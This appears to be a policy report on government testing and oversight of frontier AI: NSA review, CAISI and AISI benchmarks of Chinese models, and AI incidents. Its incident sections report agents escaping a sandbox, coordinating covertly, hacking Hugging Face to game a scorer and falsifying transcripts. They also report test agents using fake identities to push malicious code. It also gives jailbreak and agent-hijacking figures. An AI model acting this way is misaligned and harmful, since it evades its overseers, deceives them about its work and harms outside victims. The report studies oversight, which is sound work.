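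Semafor's *View* defends keeping everything private on the grounds that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, that the private sector knows more about AI safety, and that the framework is really meant to give the government a head start. If a new model can find flaws in foreign or American networks, officials have good reason to learn this first and keep quiet about it.

This is a reasonable case for an intelligence programme, but it makes the review a poor substitute for public safety testing. De Mooy expects companies to be able to advertise that a model completed the government's review. Customers would probably take that as a sign of safety, even though the review's main purpose might have been to help the NSA prepare.

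Secrecy can also reduce the number of models the government sees. People who spoke to Semafor said that companies that weren't briefed may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. If a developer outside the favoured group builds a highly capable model, officials might learn of it from news reports.

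### Who checks the NSA?

A developer that disagrees with the NSA about its model can't run the benchmark itself and may not know the threshold. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the same director sets the standard and decides who meets it. Nobody outside the process could notice a mistake in the benchmark. Such a mistake could easily happen, because AISI's tests have shown that the same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on the token budget.

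Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres to assess the models, with the agencies still making the final decision. These centres are non-profit or university-run institutions that work for the government under long-term contracts. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. In a similar arrangement, outside assessors already examine cloud computing services before a government agency authorises them.

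The plan solves the problem of clearances, and the centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and the NSA directly sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. An assessor in that position could probably catch a technical error, because correcting one would cause little embarrassment. It would find it harder to tell its main customer that the threshold was wrong. The arrangement shares some of the weakness of an auditor paid by a developer, except that the pressure comes from the government.

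Outside assessment would also take time, and the access period lasts at most 30 days. Liu thinks the delay is manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. The government could save time by having a centre check the benchmark once in advance, then re-run tests only for models that scored close to the threshold.

She also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, such as running essential services. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access in early August and no published rules for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, worried that officials could use the power against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department makes his worry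 easy to understand. Published criteria wouldn't prevent favouritism, but they would give a rejected hospital or software company a basis for objecting.

### The NSA's own interest in hacking

The NSA helps protect American government systems and also breaks into foreign ones. These jobs conflict when a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, because telling the manufacturer would help protect American systems, while staying silent would help the agency break into foreign ones. Early access to a frontier model could give the agency many such flaws. It might then be tempted to delay the model's release or withhold flaws from the people who could fix them.

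In defense of the NSA's role, people who attack networks for a living are probably the best judges of whether an AI model is good at it. Trump's order also gives defense its own institution, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury to find software flaws and distribute fixes. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its next budget. The order also calls for rules on how the government may use the models it receives, but those rules belong in the framework, and nobody outside can check whether they stop the NSA from using a developer's unreleased model for its own operations.

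The best-documented precedent for this conflict is the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, wanted a standard way to encrypt sensitive data. IBM submitted a design, the NSA helped evaluate it, and the resulting standard became official in 1977. The government published the full algorithm but kept the reasons for parts of the design secret.

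Critics were especially suspicious of the S-boxes, tables that the algorithm uses to scramble small groups of bits, and wondered whether the NSA had hidden a weakness there. The truth emerged only after two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a new attack called differential cryptanalysis in 1990. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. With a perfect cipher, those differences would look random. If some appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to learn about the key.

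DES resisted this attack surprisingly well. Even the improved 1992 version of the attack needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, which made it impractical. Small changes to the S-boxes would have made DES much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks*. IBM had known about the technique by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret because it was powerful against many other ciphers.

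The NSA's critics were wrong about the S-boxes, where the agency's secret knowledge made the public safer, but they were right about the key length. DES has a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities, and each bit removed halves the work of trying them all. According to the NSA's declassified history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War*, the agency helped IBM strengthen the algorithm against everything except this kind of brute-force search, while pressing for a 48-bit key that would have made the search 256 times easier. The two sides compromised on 56 bits.

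Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, then at Stanford, warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in under three days. Outsiders could criticize the key length immediately because it was public, but they did not learn that the S-boxes were sound until the 1990s. This supports De Mooy's case for publishing the threshold, since outsiders might then spot a bad choice even if the tests behind it stayed classified.

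### Why the state was ahead then

The NSA led the universities in cryptography for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI. For decades it employed mathematicians while few academics studied the subject and most of the best results were secret. The work required talent and patience, but not access to a private company's product. Once the NSA had a cipher's design, it could analyse the cipher for as long as it liked. Its lead lasted because its employees couldn't publish what they found.

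Even then, the state's lead over industry was smaller than its lead over the universities. According to Coppersmith, IBM understood differential cryptanalysis three years before DES became a standard. IBM, the best firm in the field, had caught up with the state on this technique, but the public didn't know because IBM had agreed to keep it secret.

In AI, the developers have the staff, the computing power and the models themselves. A model's abilities often become clear only after training, and the NSA can't test a model without access to it. Developers also have commercial reasons to announce an impressive ability, whereas IBM had an understanding with the NSA to keep one secret.

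The government still knows more about nuclear weapons because the relevant knowledge existed before the models did. Its advantage in hacking is narrower. Testers can mark most cyber tasks without classified information because an exploit either works or it doesn't, so Anthropic and AISI could both measure Mythos Preview's abilities without the NSA's secrets. The NSA is better placed to judge what a result means, for example whether a model would give a foreign intelligence service anything it didn't already have. Anthropic and the administration couldn't settle this question in June, when they disagreed about how much the jailbreak helped an attacker.

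That advantage also fades faster than NNSA's. The physics of a bomb doesn't change, so a good list of nuclear warning signs could stay useful for many years. But software companies fix flaws every week and developers release better models every few months, so a cyber threshold that made sense in August 2026 may be out of date within a year. To keep it current, the NSA will need regular access to the newest models, and developers are free to refuse it.

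## Government tests of Chinese and open-weight models

An American developer can decline to show the NSA an unfinished model, but it still sells to American customers and is subject to American regulators. The most capable open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, which have no obligations to officials in Washington or London. Western testers usually get these models at the same time as the public, either as a commercial product or as downloadable weights.

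Testing a model after its weights are published is too late to inform the decision to release them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) notes that the developer can no longer monitor or ban users, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often train the refusals away. American developers closely guard white-box access to their models, but published weights give it to testers and attackers at the same time, with no time limit and no need for permission.

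Any official power to block the overseas release of Chinese models lies with the Chinese government. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* reports that on 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with simpler licensing for open-source exports. Six days later, an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising overseas use, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

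### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. The first report, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks. The American models' lead was widest in software engineering and cyber work, where the best of them solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.

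CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. This is a concern for businesses that let an agent read their email. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. That difference matters less for an open-weight model, because a determined attacker can remove the refusals anyway.

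On 12 December CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released five weeks earlier. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. On the cyber benchmark CVE-Bench, Kimi scored 50.5%, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 and 36.7% for V3.1. On Cybench, another cyber benchmark, it tied with V3.1 at 40%, below gpt-oss. It beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI also measured censorship and found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

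The next report, of 1 May 2026, contradicted DeepSeek's claims about its new model, V4 Pro. DeepSeek's figures put it level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them used tasks that weren't public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. On well-known public mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6.

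V4 Pro's cyber score of 32% is less certain because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks. CAISI also capped each of these tasks at a million tokens, counting each token a model read as less than a full token. AISI's experiments with token budgets suggest that a higher cap could have raised all the models' cyber scores.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, covers an open-weight model that Z.ai, another Beijing company, released on 16 June. CAISI found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and similar in cyber work to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build an exploit when the request didn't mention a malicious purpose.

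### Turning scores into months

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method based on item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6's odds of success on any task are about 3 times V4 Pro's, and GPT-5.5's are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

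CAISI measures the gap in months by finding an American model at V4 Pro's level and counting back to its release. The eight-month figure probably understates how far V4 Pro trailed in software engineering, because CAISI weights five subjects equally, including mathematics, where V4 Pro was barely behind.

### Kimi K3, a week after its launch

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their findings on 23 July. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target,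 while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, but the single success shows that a model anyone will soon be able to download could take over a small, undefended network without help. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

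The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They ran only some tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. They also didn't name the leading American models, so readers can't convert the gap between those models and K3 into months. UK AISI had planned to run its usual tests once the weights were released, but by 17 November it had not listed a fuller study among its publications.

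### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

Earlier in July, UK AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber work. It tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its practice networks and on 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task. It concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

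That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading cyber model even when new, so V4 Pro's lag on that exercise must be more than seven months. Estimates of V4 Pro's lag range from two to eight months, depending on the test and the tester.

| Model | Tester | What the test covered | Lag in months |
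|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose itself | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four subjects | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber only | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |

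Both models did relatively worse on the long exercise. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones. Clark works for Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI was more cautious. It treated results from its practice networks as weaker evidence because it has few of these networks, and it couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

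AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. They were also cheaper to run. One attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although that would help little if V4 Pro always got stuck at the same step.

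### What the government testers added

Anyone with enough computing power can download these weights and test them, and private groups do. *How far behind are open models* lists METR, Epoch AI and the maker of the WeirdML benchmark among those that test open models on private tasks. It also estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Non-public tests are therefore valuable, as CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek suggests, and both governments and private groups have them.

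Governments had a clearer advantage in testing the American models used for comparison. To measure how far GLM-5.2 trailed, CAISI needed scores for the best American models with their outside filters switched off, including Mythos Preview, which wasn't available to the public. METR and Epoch AI also had early access to Mythos Preview, but a private group would have trouble getting unfiltered models from several competing firms.

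The officials also published findings on GLM-5.2 that its developer, Z.ai, had not. Z.ai reported no results on cyber capabilities, agent hijacking or safeguards, though it may have run such tests privately. A bank that wanted to know what attackers could do with GLM-5.2 would have learned nothing from Z.ai's announcement. The officials' findings added more to public knowledge than AISI's work on Mythos Preview did, because Anthropic had already published the main claim about that model.

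The institutes' official standing also helps their test results reach people who don't follow benchmarks. But readers will trust those results only if they think the officials had no stake in them, and CAISI's first report gave readers some reason to doubt that.

### Did the findings serve trade policy?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls and promotes American products abroad. When the September 2025 report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the "adversary" label in reporting the findings. A reader could fairly suspect that CAISI had been looking for reasons to favor American models.

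Some of the choices in that report support the suspicion. CAISI counted how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, but the findings it announced include no matching test for inaccurate American narratives. It based its claim that DeepSeek's models cost more to use on one American model that performed about as well as V3.1 for 35% less. That comparison depends heavily on which American model the testers pick.

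The measurements look sound, and later reports include results that a trade campaign would have left out. In May, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July, it reported that public hijacking attacks had never worked on GLM-5.2. It also used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. The best evidence that the measurements are sound is that AISI, the British institute, also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on its own hacking tasks.

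CAISI tested American models without their outside filters when it measured capability and with them when it measured safeguards. A more technical objection is that this made the models look as good as possible on both tests. But each setup suited what CAISI was measuring, and anyone who runs GLM-5.2 from the published weights gets no outside filters.

Selective publication is harder to dismiss, because the administration halted CAISI's publications in June but both July assessments of Chinese models still came out. Still, it isn't obvious that officials base trade policy on the measured gap. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations for a year, while people in Washington continue to describe China as catching up or winning. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

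### What a lag of a few months buys

Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI's estimate was three months. Open-weight models were therefore falling slightly further behind in general while, by AISI's account, they were catching up in cyber work.

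If the average lag of about four months holds, keeping a dangerous closed model from the public only delays the danger, because someone else will publish an open-weight model of similar ability that nobody can withdraw. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. An open-weight model of similar ability would appear in early August if the lag is four months, in early November if it is seven months (AISI's upper figure), and in early December if it is eight months (CAISI's figure).

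The benefit of the delay depends on how much defenders fix in that time, so it matters when they learn of a new model's abilities. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. Officials who learned of it on the first day of that use would have had about five and a half months to prepare, not four. The delay is also one argument for concentrating oversight on the largest developers, where new abilities tend to appear first.

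Kimi K3 was a partial check on these dates. Three months after the Mythos Preview announcement, K3 was the best open-weight model and scored 32% on ExploitBench, well below the 57% that CAISI had recorded for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain K3's weakness at exploits. Withholding a model may itself lengthen the lag, because other developers can't distil a model they can't use.

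An open-weight model can also match an older closed model while still trailing the newest one. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2, which had 51 points on a general index, to a closed model 3.4 months older. By then, the closed model Claude Fable 5 had 60 points. Defenders with access to the newest closed models should therefore have better tools than attackers who rely on open-weight ones.

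In late October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by 4 November, almost seven months after the Mythos Preview announcement. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had removed hacking material from the training data because it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, but still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures.

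Moonshot's filtering of the training data may not remain effective once other people have the weights. UK AISI studied the same method in open-weight protein models and found that it worked, but that further training might undo it. AISI or CAISI could test whether this is true of K3.1 Pro by training the published model on hacking material without Moonshot's permission, but attackers could start the same training just as soon.

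## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack: who found out and who investigated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and told law enforcement. Several days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

### From the break-in to the public explanation

OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the agents' activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to keep the models off the internet.

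Agents got out of that environment on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later dated the start of the hacking to 9 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). The starting date therefore depends partly on which actions count as the attack.

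When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but not which model powered them. The company first tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim's investigators from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2 instead, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI had assessed earlier that month.

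OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

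This discovery came from an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would have needed another clue to make the discovery.

Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Reuters' sources give a different date. They say that on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI recognised its agent as the source of the attack. OpenAI's version seems more likely, because it includes details that Hugging Face could contradict, such as the matching credentials. OpenAI didn't begin stopping the evaluation until 19 July, so if it knew on the 16th, it let the agents run for three more days.

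### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. The company's report describes several warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board and to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the evaluation.
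- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and made repairs.

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time. It also acknowledges that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

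This complicates the question of when OpenAI knew. An engineer could see an odd message, or a responder could repair a server, without understanding that agents were attacking another company. On 5 July OpenAI had most of the evidence that its containment was failing, but apparently nobody with the authority to halt the tests had put it together.

The American government was paying close attention to OpenAI during these weeks, but its focus was the release of GPT-5.6. At officials' request, OpenAI had delayed the model's general release until 9 July, a day after agents in OpenAI's tests had reached the internet. The research model that did most of the damage was never going on sale, and pre-deployment testing has no obvious point at which to examine such a model, however good the testers are.

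### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly.

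They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents coordinated the work of many others. Agents often joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

The two reports differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR's researchers concluded that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

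The evaluation encouraged this. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. METR found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Scored accurately, these agents would have failed those tasks, even though they were showing that they could break into a real company.

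METR is open about the investigation's limits. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. The investigation also did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company responded. METR could therefore say a great deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know.

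The researchers also had to let AI agents read most of the transcripts, and they expect that some errors remain. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it provided nearly 1,200 from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR estimates that it ended up with a little over 90% of OpenAI's agents' message board activity from 7 to 13 July.

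OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says readers can see where OpenAI removed anything important. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it was aware the investigation might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions. A government investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

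One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong commented that OpenAI had imposed "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for independence. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested making it compulsory for severe incidents. METR itself had argued for investigations that trace misbehaviour back to training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months; a narrower one took six days.

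### What governments did

In its announcement of 16 July, Hugging Face credited its own staff and AI tools with detecting the attack and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that the FBI knew about the attack well before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. It is unclear what the FBI did next, and it declined to comment to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*.

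An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. One source in that article said OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. Neither gave a date for the first contact.

Most of the public action came from legislators and state prosecutors. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that the agents had escaped and that OpenAI had not noticed in real time.

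Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and other states also requested information (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight broke the state's consumer protection law. That law is poorly suited to an accident in a private test that did not affect OpenAI's customers. But a subpoena can cover matters that METR had agreed to leave out, such as the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue.

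In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He sent Sam Altman 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). By then OpenAI, METR and Redwood had published their findings, so the inquiry could start from a detailed record produced entirely by private organisations.

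### AISI's own incident

The British government found similar behaviour in one of its own tests, without help from a developer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in late July that compared two practice networks by running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents access to the live internet, partly so that they could download tools.

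In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

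Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs with other models. These figures are weak evidence of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

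OpenAI's agents had escaped, but AISI had itself given these agents outside access and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. It says that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The first unsanctioned actions came on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure had given AISI a prominent reason to do so.

AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, and within an hour it stopped the runs and isolated the machines. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day. Cyber Daily reports that AISI published its account on 4 August. AISI plans to have METR review the incident. It has also decided to monitor tests as they run, because its existing tools weren't designed to watch the agents and detected the problem only afterwards.

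AISI had learned of Mythos Preview's hacking ability from the developer, but it discovered this behaviour through its own tests. Those tests gave a government early knowledge of something important, but they also exposed members of the public to agents that the government had released onto the internet without some of their usual safeguards. Moving dangerous tests from companies to governments would not remove that risk.

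### Discovery and notification

The knowledge lag, as defined earlier, starts when the developer learns of an incident. That works for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was studying from the start, but it leaves out the days when OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. The total delay before officials learn of an incident consists of discovery, which runs from the event until the agents' operator learns of it, and notification, which runs from then until the responsible government does.

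The second part was much longer in another OpenAI case, which involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access happened on 18 June, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

| Case | Event begins | Operator learns | Government learns | Discovery | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Of the attack by 16 July, and of OpenAI's role by 21 July | 9 days | 1 day at most |
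| Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | 3 days | Same day |

The Hugging Face row uses OpenAI's date for its discovery. If the 16 July date from Reuters' sources is right, discovery took five days and notification could have taken up to five more.

Better monitoring would lead to earlier discovery. OpenAI now uses automated systems to read its agents' written reasoning, and it claims that these would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote down what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim with hindsight, and METR's agreement with the company excluded checking the claim. A day's warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The alert of 27 June gave OpenAI two weeks' warning and the alert of 5 July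 gave it six days' warning, but the evaluation was running again when the attack began.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, METR's researchers found that agents had falsified small parts. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two groups may be describing different records, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. A monitor that agents can't access is safer than one that relies on the agents' own accounts of what they did.

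A reporting duty would shorten the time developers take to notify the government, a delay that some American states have begun to address with incident-reporting laws. If developers had to report an incident within three days of learning of it, officials would have heard about the Medicare case 7 to 37 days sooner, but still at least 47 days after the access. The rule would have saved no time in the Hugging Face case because, by OpenAI's dates, the company told the public within a day.

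The duty would achieve more if it also covered near misses. On 5 July OpenAI knew about an administrator-level break-in inside its own research systems. A three-day deadline for reporting it would have fallen on 8 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began. Officials might not have known what to do with such a report, and they would receive many about incidents that came to nothing. A developer might also look less hard for problems it would have to report, so without a monitoring requirement the duty could delay discovery even as it sped up notification.

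Hugging Face knew of the attack first, then law enforcement, and OpenAI last. This doesn't fit the belief that officials mostly catch up with developers, which assumes that the developer knows first. The FBI knew early on that there had been an attack but, as far as the published accounts show, not who was behind it. Hugging Face had the log of the attack and OpenAI had the stolen credentials, and they found the connection only when they compared evidence on 20 July. An agency that received reports from both victims and developers could have looked for that connection from 16 July, provided OpenAI had reported what it found on the 5th.

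## Two government testing institutes: the United States and the United Kingdom

To match a victim's report with a developer's, an agency would need money, skilled staff, a steady supply of information from developers and enough independence to act on what it found. CAISI and AISI began with much the same job but now differ a great deal, so comparing them helps show what a government evaluator needs.

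### Money, staff and legal standing

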